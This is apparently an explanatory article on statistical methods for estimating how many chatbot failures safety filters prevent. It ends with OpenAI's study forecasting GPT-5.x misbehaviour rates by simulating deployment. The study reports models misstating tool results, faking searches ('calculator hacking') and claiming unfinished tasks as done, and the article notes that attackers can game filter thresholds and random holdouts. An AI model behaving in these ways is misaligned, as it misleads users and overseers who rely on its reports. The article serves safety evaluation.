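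To get around this, Meijerink and colleagues fitted a model to 750 patients treated with photons before protons became available, then used it to predict how the 93 proton patients would have fared with photons. The predicted rate of swallowing problems was 47% and the actual rate was 25%, so protons appeared to prevent problems in 22% of these patients (95% confidence interval 13–31%). The chatbot's operator could do the same with logs from before the filter's launch, if the AI model hasn't changed since.

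Hidden confounding is possible even with a fixed rule. The rule for proton therapy used each patient's planned proton dose, which nobody had recorded for the earlier patients. If that dose gives further information about a patient's risk under photon therapy, the predictions for the selected patients will be biased.

Meijerink and colleagues also checked the model on 207 later patients who still received photons. Its average error was zero, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. This is reassuring about whether the model stayed accurate over time, but the rule had not selected these patients for protons, so the model could still be wrong about the patients the rule did select. The equivalent for the chatbot would be to check predictions on ordinary messages and assume that predictions on sensitive ones are just as good.

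### Just above and just below a threshold

Many safeguards turn on when a risk score passes a threshold. Suppose the chatbot's filter runs on messages that score above 0.8. A message scoring 0.79 is much like one scoring 0.81, but only the second is filtered. If 2% of messages fail just below the threshold and 0.5% fail just above it, the filter prevents about 1.5 failures per 100 messages scoring near 0.8. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

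The analyst doesn't need to know everything that affects failures, as long as nothing except the filter changes abruptly at 0.8. That condition could fail if attackers can work out their scores and reword their messages to score just below the threshold.

The result applies only near the threshold. It could help an operator decide whether to raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, but it gives no information about messages that score 0.99, which may cause most of the failures if the operator removes the filter.

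In practice, other mechanisms may switch a safeguard on below the threshold or off above it. The analyst then divides the jump in failures by the jump in the share of messages filtered:

effect = (failure rate just above − failure rate just below) / (share filtered just above − share filtered just below)

If reviewers turn the filter on for a random 20% of messages just below the threshold and off for a random 10% just above, the failure rates become 1.7% below and 0.65% above. The share filtered rises from 20% to 90% across the threshold, so dividing the −1.05-point difference in failure rates by 0.70 again gives an effect of −1.5 points.

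Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook hid comments when a classifier's score for violence and incitement passed one threshold, and deleted them when it passed a higher one. Among users with no recent violations, those just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion lowered this average by about 0.12, while hiding comments had no significant effect.

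Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that hiding might do more at a different threshold. Their estimate for deletion also compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. Similarly, if an operator warns users at one score and blocks their requests at a higher one, its estimate for blocking would show how much blocking adds to a warning, not what would happen without either.

### When a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees

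Sometimes a decision makes one of the outcomes impossible to observe. A court can see whether a defendant skips trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Doctors face it when they withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, because nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered.

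D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the problem at a company that gave small loans. When an AI system would have rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, he could easily check the system's decision, because the company knew whether the applicant had repaid. But when the system would have approved an applicant whom the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

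Filters have the same asymmetry. The filter in the example blocked 200 replies to sensitive messages and let 20 failures through. The operator can assess a stricter filter, which blocks everything the current one does and more, by running it on the existing log and counting how many of the 20 failures it would have blocked. A more lenient filter might release 50 of the 200 blocked replies. The operator doesn't know how many of those 50 would have been failures, so total failures across all messages could range from 69 to 119. The width of that range is the number of replies that the current filter blocks and the new one would allow.

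*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. The analyst takes the defendants released by the most lenient judge, ranks them by an algorithm's predicted risk, and removes the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The remaining defendants were all released, so their outcomes are known and the analyst can compare the algorithm with the stricter judge. The comparison requires that the judges received similar cases, for example through random assignment. Contraction also can't assess an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

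*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats random assignment to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects the decision but can affect the outcome only through it.

An operator could create one by running a strict and a lenient version of its routing system on randomly chosen servers. Suppose the strict version filters messages as in the table above, and the lenient one filters 60% of malicious messages and 20% of benign ones. On the lenient servers, the unfiltered failures amount to 2.2% of all sensitive messages, and the filter runs on another 40%, whose unfiltered outcomes are unknown. The failure rate without the filter is therefore between 2.2% and 42.2% for sensitive messages, and the total is between 142 and 942. The strict servers alone would give a range of 101 to 1,901. (Both ranges assume that the system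 filters ordinary messages without regard to risk.)

Random assignment gives a clearer answer when the operator only wants to compare the two versions. The servers receive the same mix of messages, so the version that lets fewer failures through must be stopping more of them. D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues used this to calculate the exact difference in accuracy between two live systems, even though many outcomes remain hidden. They could give only a range for a system that had not run live.

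*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range if the decision-maker knew things that aren't in the records. A single answer requires assumptions equivalent to exchangeability and positivity.

### How strong would the hidden reason have to be?

Worst-case ranges are often too wide to guide a decision, while the single estimate of 126 assumes there are no hidden causes. A sensitivity analysis avoids both extremes by calculating the failure rate for hidden causes of different strengths.

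Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst choose upper and lower limits for δ(x). One option is to assume that cases with unknown outcomes would have failed at most Γ times as often as similar cases with known ones. For the chatbot, let d be the actual ratio for sensitive messages, so that the filtered ones would have failed d times as often without the filter as the unfiltered ones did. The total without the filter has three parts:

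- 98 failures on ordinary messages
- 2.8 failures on the 200 unfiltered sensitive messages
- 1,800 × 1.4% × d = 25.2d failures on the filtered sensitive messages

The total is 100.8 + 25.2d.

| d | Failures per 100,000 messages without the filter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 |
| 1 (exchangeability) | 126 |
| 2 | 151 |
| 3 | 176 |
| 3.86 (the truth) | 198 |
| 5 | 227 |
| 71.4 (every filtered sensitive message would have failed) | 1,901 |

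If the filter ran on every message, the same calculation would give a total of 68.4 + 2.2d. Here d is the failure rate that the unfiltered sensitive messages would have had with the filter, divided by the failure rate of the filtered sensitive messages. Even if d were 5, the total would be only about 79. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the filter reduces failures, but doesn't know by how much.

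The ordinary messages need a check too. If, without the filter, the 9,800 filtered ones would have failed at twice the rate of the unfiltered ones, the total number of failures without the filter would rise by about 10.

An operator may find it easier to ask what value of d would change its decision. If it would remove the filter only for a total below 150, the critical value is 1.95, and it has to judge whether the filtered sensitive messages could have been about twice as dangerous as the unfiltered ones. Rambachan and colleagues call this critical value the breakdown level. As an example, they studied a credit score using loan applications to an Australian bank. When they ignored hidden confounding, the score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much confounding it would take to eliminate that difference.

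The marginal sensitivity model instead limits how strongly the hidden reason affects who gets the safeguard. Let e(x) be the chance that a message of kind x goes unfiltered, and e(x, u) the chance when the hidden reason u is also known. The analyst chooses a number Λ and assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

The odds that a sensitive message goes unfiltered are 1 to 9 overall and 1 to 99 if it is malicious. Malice lowers the odds by a factor of 11, so Λ must be at least 11. For an outcome such as failure, this assumption means that d lies between 1/Λ and Λ. With Λ = 11, the total without the filter is between 103 and 378. The range includes the true total, 198, but goes much higher because it allows for a hidden reason that predicts failure better than malice does.

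Rambachan and colleagues prefer to put limits on the outcomes, because it is hard to say how unrecorded information influenced a judge or doctor. That influence may be easier to determine when software assigns the safeguards. An operator that has deleted the account histories can still read its old routing code to see how much a history of abuse changed the chance of filtering.

### Choosing a plausible range

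An analyst can get a rough idea of d from a feature that the log contains. If the chatbot's log had not recorded message type, the analyst would have to compare all filtered messages with all unfiltered ones. According to the log, the filtered messages would have failed about 0.30% of the time without the filter, and the unfiltered ones about 0.10%. Leaving out message type therefore corresponds to a d of about 3. If account history could matter as much as message type, the analyst should consider totals up to about 176. The true total is higher than that, so this comparison can't set a safe upper limit.

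Rambachan and colleagues also show how to use a proxy, a related outcome that is available for every case. For example, a lender that rejected someone's mortgage application might know whether that person later defaulted on a credit card. The chatbot's operator could use a classifier that predicts from a message whether the unfiltered model would fail. Suppose it predicts failure for 5% of the filtered sensitive messages and is wrong on 3% of the unfiltered ones. If it is wrong equally often on the filtered ones, the model would have failed on between 2% and 8% of them without the filter. The total would then be between 137 and 245. However, the classifier may make more mistakes on filtered messages if attackers write them to look harmless.

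Chance error widens all of these ranges. The figure of 25.2 depends on about three failures among 200 messages, so it could easily have been half or twice as large. When a log has many features, the analyst also needs statistical models to estimate the limits. Rambachan and colleagues give a doubly robust method for this. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 500 features, its squared error was 1.9% higher than that of an ideal method that knew the true failure and assignment rates, compared with 18.4% higher for a simpler method.

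A sensitivity analysis shows the operator how much the estimate depends on the hidden reason, but not how strong that reason was. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that sensitivity analyses of care after cardiac arrest don't show what would have happened to the patients whose recovery nobody could observe.

### Small random holdouts

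The most direct way to learn the failure rate without the safeguard is to switch it off for a small random sample of messages, called a holdout. Because the sample is random, no hidden factor affects which messages go unfiltered.

Suppose the chatbot's operator leaves a random 1% of sensitive messages unfiltered as a holdout. Out of 10 million messages, 200,000 are sensitive, so the holdout contains 2,000. The chatbot will fail on about 100 of these, compared with 20 if the filter had been on. The estimated overall failure rate without the filter will be about 198 per 100,000 messages instead of 126, with a standard error of about 10.

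The experiment causes about 80 additional failures. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two objections to such experiments in content moderation: the content that stays up may harm other people, and malicious users could exploit the randomness. If each message has a 1% chance of going unfiltered, an attacker who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unfiltered reply. The operator can prevent this by randomising accounts instead of messages, but attackers may then open more accounts.

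Leaving the most dangerous users out of the holdout protects people from the worst failures, but it also prevents the operator from estimating the failure rate on the messages that matter most. Suppose the operator could identify and exempt every malicious message. The operator would learn from the holdout that benign sensitive messages fail 1% of the time, which would account for 10 failures per 100,000 messages, in addition to the 98 from ordinary ones. But the 1,000 malicious messages could add anything from 0 to 1,000 more, so the total would be between 108 and 1,108.

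Some forms of randomisation are safer. The operator could randomly vary the filter's threshold, as in the Bing experiment, and if the changes were small, only borderline messages would be at risk. The operator could also add the filter to a random sample of messages that normally go without it. That would cause some inconvenience and few failures, but it would improve only the estimate of the failure rate with the filter on every message, which was already close.

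The operator can combine a small holdout with its much larger log. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study logs in which users choose their own language model. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate its replies more highly, so comparing the models' average ratings would be misleading. They prove that a randomised experiment, together with a record of what each model would write, is enough to estimate the models' true average scores. The log can make the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment.

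Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, with simulated user choices. They measured how far the recommended model's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings, the shortfall was 0.0170 using those ratings alone and 0.0128 using the best method that used a log of 2,000 ratings. With 200 randomised ratings, using those ratings alone did slightly better, with a shortfall of 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

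A safeguard's operator would need far more randomised cases because most messages don't fail, whereas nearly every summary gets an informative score. In a holdout of 200 sensitive messages, only about ten would fail even without the filter. If even ten failures would be too dangerous, the operator has to get its randomised data from an evaluation in which no user receives the replies.

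## Which estimate should be believed when the two methods disagree?

An operator with both a deployment log and a randomised evaluation can estimate the same failure rate in two ways. The log-based estimate adjusts the deployment's outcomes for how the operator assigned the safeguard. The transported estimate applies the evaluation's failure rates to the deployment's mix of messages. For the chatbot whose system secretly recognises malicious users, the log-based estimate without the filter is 126 failures per 100,000 messages, but the true rate is 198.

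Suppose the evaluators hire professional attackers, so that 80% of the sensitive test messages are malicious, compared with 50% in the deployment. Neither dataset records which messages are malicious. Without the filter, the model fails on 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1% = 7.4% of the sensitive test messages, so the transported estimate is 98 + 2,000 × 7.4% = 246 failures.

With a log of 100,000 messages and an evaluation of 200,000, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 24. They differ by 120, so chance is not the explanation. The truth lies between them, but only because their biases have opposite signs. The log contains too few malicious messages without the filter, and the evaluation contains too many. Other evaluations, or another question, would give a different pattern:

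| Failure rate wanted | Malicious share of sensitive test messages | Log-based | Transported | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 80% | 126 | 246 | 198 |
| Without the filter | 20% | 126 | 150 | 198 |
| Without the filter | 5% | 126 | 126 | 198 |
| With the filter on every message | 80% | 71 | 79 | 69 |

In the second row, the test messages are too mild, so both estimates are too low. The third row could occur if the evaluators took their test messages from the unfiltered part of the log, where 5% of the sensitive messages are malicious. The two estimates are then equal, and both are wrong by 72. In the last row, both are too high because malicious messages are overrepresented both in the evaluation and among the filtered messages in the log. Averaging the two estimates helps in the first row, but in the other rows the average is no better than the closer estimate.

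### Why the data can't show which assumption failed

Voter and colleagues simulated this problem with a treatment instead of a filter. They wanted the mean squared error of a prediction model if everyone in an observational study received treatment, and they estimated it from that study and from a randomised trial. A hidden variable could break exchangeability between the treatment groups in the observational study, between the two populations, both or neither. Voter and colleagues averaged the results over 500 simulations for each case:

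| Exchangeability that fails | Observational estimate | Transported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Between populations | Unbiased | Too low |
| Between treatment groups | Biased | Unbiased |
| Both | Too low | Too low |

When exchangeability between populations failed, the hidden variable made outcomes more variable in the observational population than in the trial, so the trial made the predictions look too accurate. When exchangeability between treatment groups failed, treated people had lower outcomes than similar untreated people would have had if treated. These directions come from the simulation's design. A hidden variable that made outcomes less variable would have made the transported estimate too high.

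Comparing an observational analysis with a trial is called benchmarking. Dahabreh, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized trials and their observational emulations*, set out its logic. If all the assumptions behind both estimates hold, cases with the same features and the same treatment must have the same average outcome in both datasets:

E[Y | X, S = 1, A = a] = E[Y | X, S = 0, A = a]

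An analyst can check this because it involves only recorded quantities. The chatbot fails the check because unfiltered sensitive messages fail 7.4% of the time in the evaluation and 1.4% in the log, so at least one assumption must be false. The data are consistent with the log's unfiltered messages being unusually safe, the test messages being unusually dangerous, or both.

*A Double Machine Learning Approach for Combining Experimental and Observational Studies* (Parikh, Morucci and colleagues, 2023) proves that no estimator can be right in every case where at least one of the two kinds of exchangeability holds. For the chatbot, such an estimator would have to return 126 if the log were sound and 246 if the evaluation were sound, from identical data.

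### How much agreement is worth

Voter and colleagues also compared the methods on real patients from the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which enrolled people with heart disease in the 1970s and offered them a trial of bypass surgery plus medical therapy against medical therapy alone. Its researchers also followed the people who declined the trial and chose their own treatment. Of the 1,686 patients with complete data, 731 were in the trial and 955 were not.

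Dahabreh and colleagues analysed the same patients in 2018. Among those who chose their own treatment, a major coronary artery was on average 48% blocked in patients who had surgery and 32% in patients who didn't. In the trial, which assigned treatment at random, the figures were 36% and 35%. Analysts can adjust for the blockage because it was recorded, but patients and doctors may also have considered things that nobody recorded.

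Voter and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on half of the non-trial patients to predict death within ten years. They then estimated its Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, if all non-trial patients had surgery and if none did. For surgery, the observational and transported estimates were close. For medical therapy, they differed slightly, but their confidence intervals overlapped substantially. Voter and colleagues think this difference could reflect a mild violation of one of the exchangeability assumptions. For example, the data didn't include earlier operations on the aorta or peripheral arteries, which help predict long-term survival.

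Parikh and colleagues tested the same study for a violation and found no evidence of one, with p-values of 0.29 for medical therapy and 0.92 for surgery. Surgery lowered the death rate by an estimated 1.3 percentage points in the trial and 2.2 points in the observational data. These estimates are close, but their standard errors were 3.2 and 3.4 points, so two estimates of the same effect could differ by as much as nine points by chance, and the comparison would not have revealed a moderate bias.

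Errors can also cancel. If the chatbot's evaluation found 24 more failures than the log on sensitive messages and 24 fewer on ordinary ones, the totals would match. The operator should therefore compare the failure rates for each kind of message as well as the totals.

Medical researchers have made enough of these comparisons to show how often the results agree. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 pairs, each made up of a trial and an observational analysis designed to imitate it. The difference between the two results was within the range expected from chance in 79% of all pairs, and in 87% of the 62 pairs where the imitation was closest. If chance were the only source of disagreement, the figure would be about 95%. The correlation between the estimated effects was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83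 among the close imitations.

This record is encouraging for careful observational work, but it may overstate how well the methods perform. The observational analyses all came after the trial results had been reported, so the analysts could have known what answer to expect, and some failed attempts may not have been published. The review also compared relative effects of treatments, such as risk ratios, rather than the risks themselves. Failure rates are harder to carry over from one setting to another than relative effects are, so the record may be a poor guide to how well the methods estimate them.

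Agreement is still useful when the operator has questions that the evaluation can't answer. *Benchmarking Observational Analyses* (Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to imitate a trial of removing blood clots during treatment for heart attacks. Like the trial, the records showed no difference in deaths or further heart attacks after one year. The paper then used the records to study outcomes after three years and in groups that the trial had underrepresented. Similarly, if the chatbot's log and evaluation agreed on English messages, the operator would have more reason to trust the log on languages that the evaluation left out. This assumes that the system chose which messages to filter in the same way in every language.

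### Combining the two datasets

If all the assumptions hold, the analyst can pool the outcomes from both datasets. The joint estimator calculates one failure rate for each kind of message under safeguard a, regardless of where the message came from, and averages these rates over the deployment's mix:

E[ E[Y | X, A = a] | S = 0 ]

Suppose the log has no hidden confounding and the test messages are as dangerous as the deployed ones, so that both datasets correctly give 198 failures without the filter. The standard errors are:

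| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Log alone | 33 |
| Evaluation alone | 14 |
| Average of the two, weighted by the inverse of their variances | 13 |
| Joint estimator | 9 |

The joint estimator does better than the weighted average because it combines the data separately for each kind of message. The log supplies 88,200 of the 138,200 unfiltered ordinary messages, and the evaluation supplies 50,000 of the 50,200 unfiltered sensitive ones. The weighted average gives the whole log a low weight because the log has few sensitive messages, which wastes most of its evidence about ordinary ones.

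Dahabreh and colleagues show that, in large samples, the joint estimator's smallest achievable variance is never larger than that of either separate estimator. The joint estimator uses more outcomes to estimate the same quantity. Voter and colleagues show the same for measures of a model's predictive accuracy. In the heart study, the joint estimates for surgery had narrower confidence intervals than those from either separate analysis.

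This precision is harmful if an assumption is false. With 80% of the sensitive test messages malicious and the log confounded, the joint estimate is 246 for a log of 100,000 messages, 212 for 10 million and 150 for 100 million. As the log grows, the estimate falls past the true value of 198 towards 126, because a larger log gets more weight relative to the evaluation but is just as biased.

A common precaution is to test whether the datasets differ and pool them only if the test finds no difference. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that the test can miss a bias when the trial is small, and *Considerations for the Integration of Randomized Controlled Trials and Real-World Data* (2026) likewise says that finding no difference doesn't guarantee exchangeability. For the chatbot, the test is weak because the log has only 200 unfiltered sensitive messages. If 20% of the sensitive test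 messages are malicious, the estimates of 126 and 150 differ by only one standard error, so the operator would probably pool them. The pooled estimate would be about 150, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 133 to 167, which excludes the true value.

There is also a limit on how much any method can gain by borrowing from data of unknown quality. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes a result about confidence intervals that remain valid whatever the size of the observational bias. Unless the analyst already knows that the bias is small, such an interval can be narrower than the trial-only interval by at most a constant factor. Parikh and colleagues similarly show that if the observational data are confounded but the trial's results carry over, adding the observational outcomes doesn't improve precision in large samples.

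### Knowledge that can settle the disagreement

The operator can't tell from the numbers which assumption is false, so they need to know how each dataset was produced. Parikh and colleagues give two examples in which the same test led to opposite conclusions.

In a Tennessee experiment, schools randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Other schools in the same districts supplied observational data. On a test scored from about 400 to 800, pupils in small classes at these other schools scored about 23 points higher than comparable pupils whom the experiment had put in small classes. The organisers had chosen the other schools for their similarity, so Parikh and colleagues assumed that the experiment's results applied there too. They concluded that something unrecorded had influenced which pupils at the other schools were in small classes. If the schools were not similar enough,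 the 23 points could instead reflect differences between the schools.

In the second example, they compared a job-training experiment with a national survey of incomes. Nobody in the survey data had received the training, so selection into training within the survey couldn't explain the difference. They concluded that the experiment's participants differed from the survey's in ways the analysis hadn't captured. After they removed people without close matches, the test no longer showed a difference.

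For a safeguard, the relevant knowledge might include the following:

| What the operator knows | Estimate it favours |
|---|---|
| The log contains everything that the routing software used to assign the filter | Log-based |
| Reviewers switched the filter on when they felt uneasy | Transported |
| The test messages are a random sample of all deployed messages | Transported |
| Professional attackers wrote the test messages | Log-based |
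| Many failures in the deployment go unreported | Transported |
| The log has important features, such as account history, that the evaluation lacks | Log-based |
| Nearly all deployed messages already have the safeguard setting of interest | Log-based |

Several of these may be true at once. The chatbot's operator knows that its system filters the messages it considers dangerous and that attackers wrote the test messages. The first fact suggests that 126 is too low and the second that 246 is too high, so the operator has reason to believe the truth is between them. When the filter is on for every message, both facts suggest that the estimates are too high, so the operator should treat 71 as an upper limit instead of looking between 71 and 79.

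With the filter, the log gives an estimate of 71 and the evaluation gives 79. Selection can't easily explain the difference, because the filter already runs on 90% of the deployment's sensitive messages. For 79 to be right, the other 10% would have to fail at nearly five times the rate of the messages that the system chose to filter, even if they were filtered too. That is implausible if the system can recognise danger at all, so the evaluation's test messages are probably too hard.

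An operator who reaches this conclusion can still take the filter's effect from the evaluation, as the statin study took its effect from trials. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (Campbell and Remiro-Azócar, 2026) describes a similar approach, which medical agencies prefer when comparing treatments across separate trials. It links the trials through a treatment they share, and here the filter is the link. The log contains 19.4 failures among the 1,800 filtered sensitive messages, and the evaluation shows that the filter prevents 80% of failures on such messages, so there would have been 19.4 / 0.2 = 97 failures without the filter. Adding the 2.8 failures on unfiltered sensitive messages and the 98 on ordinary ones gives the true total of 198.

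The calculation works because the filter prevents the same percentage of failures on malicious and benign messages, so it doesn't matter that the test has too many malicious messages. If the filter prevented only 70% of failures on the deployed messages, the true total would be 166, but the operator would still calculate 198.

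## Can the missing outcomes be produced by running the model again?

An AI operator can approximate what would have happened without a safeguard by sending a logged message to the same model again with the safeguard switched off. No user receives the new reply, so the operator avoids the additional failures that a holdout causes.

Suppose the chatbot's operator replays all 100,000 logged messages without the filter. The replay includes every message from the malicious users whom the system recognised, so the operator doesn't need the log to identify them. The replay produces about 198 failures, which is the true figure, whereas adjusting the log gave an estimate of 126.

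With the replay, the operator no longer has to assume exchangeability or positivity of safeguards. Exchangeability holds because the filtered and unfiltered groups now contain the same messages, and positivity holds because the operator can run any message under any setting. The operator still has to assume that the replayed model behaves as the deployed one would, which is part of consistency, and that future messages will resemble the logged ones.

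Replays can also reveal how failures are spread across messages. If each message i has its own chance p_i of failing, and the operator runs n messages K times each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK)

Running each message more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose that 5% of replies to the 2,000 sensitive messages fail. If every message has a one-in-twenty chance of failing, running each one ten times instead of once cuts the standard error from about 10 failures to about 3. If one message in twenty always fails, the standard error stays at about 10, and the operator needs more messages to reduce it. The operator can tell from the repeated runs which case applies, and which messages the filter helps with or makes worse.

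### When the blocked text already exists

Some safeguards don't require a new run. When an output filter blocks finished replies, the operator can save them and have someone grade them. In the earlier example, such a filter blocked 200 replies and let 20 failures through, so the total without the filter could be anywhere from 118 to 318 failures. If graders find 80 failures among the 200 blocked replies, the total is 98 + 20 + 80 = 198.

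Running the model again shows what happens to each reply, but not what the user would have written next. The same limit applies when the operator runs a stricter filter over the existing log.

Other safeguards change what the model writes, or prevent it from writing anything, so the log doesn't contain the missing reply:

| Safeguard | How to get the outcome without it |
|---|---|
| Filter that blocks finished replies | Save the blocked replies and grade them |
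| Filter that stops a reply partway through | Let the model finish the reply offline |
| Human reviewer who edits replies | Save and grade the drafts |
| Filter that blocks the user's message | Run the model on the message |
| System prompt | Run the model again without it |
| Safeguard that starts partway through a conversation | Run the next reply again, and find a way to continue the conversation |

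The last row is the hardest case. In the two-turn example, where a safeguard started in 800 flagged conversations, the operator could keep each conversation up to the user's second message and generate the final reply without the safeguard. About 160 of these replies would be failures. In a three-turn conversation, however, the user's third message responds to the original second reply, which the replay has replaced.

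### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale, but with a new model in place of the old one instead of a new safeguard. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once ChatGPT's users had it. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
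2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, settle on a fixed grading procedure for each, and count how often each occurs. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

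In potential-outcomes terms, the treatment here is the model instead of the safeguard. The forecast is E[Y^new | old deployment], the new model's failure rate on the old model's prompts, but the target is E[Y^new | new deployment], its failure rate on the prompts from its own deployment.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before replying. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to the conversations that remained.

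They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, so the forecasts predict how often this grader will flag a reply, which may differ from the true failure rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 replies in every 100,000, both the forecast and the measured rate would be too high by that amount, and they could still agree closely.

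The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumed that each kind of failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The researchers converted those results into rates using the past relationship between each model's score and its failure rate in use.

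### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting large changes. In 13 cases across the three releases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in all four.

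The challenging prompts missed three of the 13 because no model had produced extremist content in response to them, so they could not show a change. Real users did get such content, at rates up to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had no advantage for the 14 smaller changes, where it was right in 8 and the challenging prompts were right in 9.

Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very close and others were far off:

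| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

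Across 20 kinds of failure in three releases (60 pairs), the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcomes. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the observed rates correlate almost as strongly with GPT-5.2's old rates (about 0.87) as with the simulation's forecasts (about 0.88).

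OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change also gave a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and its worst error was about a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the paper's forecasts.

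The formal test agrees. For each kind of failure, the researchers scored a forecast p using the negative log-likelihood,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of failures among N real replies. A forecast gets a worse score the more surprising it makes the observed count. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three kinds account for most of that result. The simulation did much better on tool results and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

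Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. These comparisons need care because nobody knows before the release which rates will change, and because the no-change forecast is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11 kinds in the first group.

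The simulation can find new kinds of failure, which old rates can't do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. It is the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so the search has been tested on one real case. Failures too rare to appear in the sample, which for OpenAI means those in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, require other methods.

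### Corrections after the outcomes were known

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, both of which had favoured the simulation. A coding error had made the challenging-prompts estimates worse. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look far too low.

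| Version of the analysis | Simulation against no change (p) | Simulation against challenging prompts (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers warn against treating it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They were right to fix the mistakes and publish all three versions. Still, the evidence that the simulation gives better rates than challenging prompts is weaker than it appeared from the 0.006 figure, and it depends on forecasts they revised after the release.

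### Where the errors came from

The researchers could separate two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. They write "5.4 → 5.2" for GPT-5.4 answering prompts from GPT-5.2's deployment, which was the actual forecast, and "5.4 → 5.4" for GPT-5.4 answering prompts from its own deployment.

| Comparison | What differs | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 with real use of GPT-5.4 | Only the conditions in which the model runs | Environment |
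| 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 | Only the prompts | Prompt distribution |
| 5.4 → 5.2 with real use of GPT-5.4 | Both | Total |

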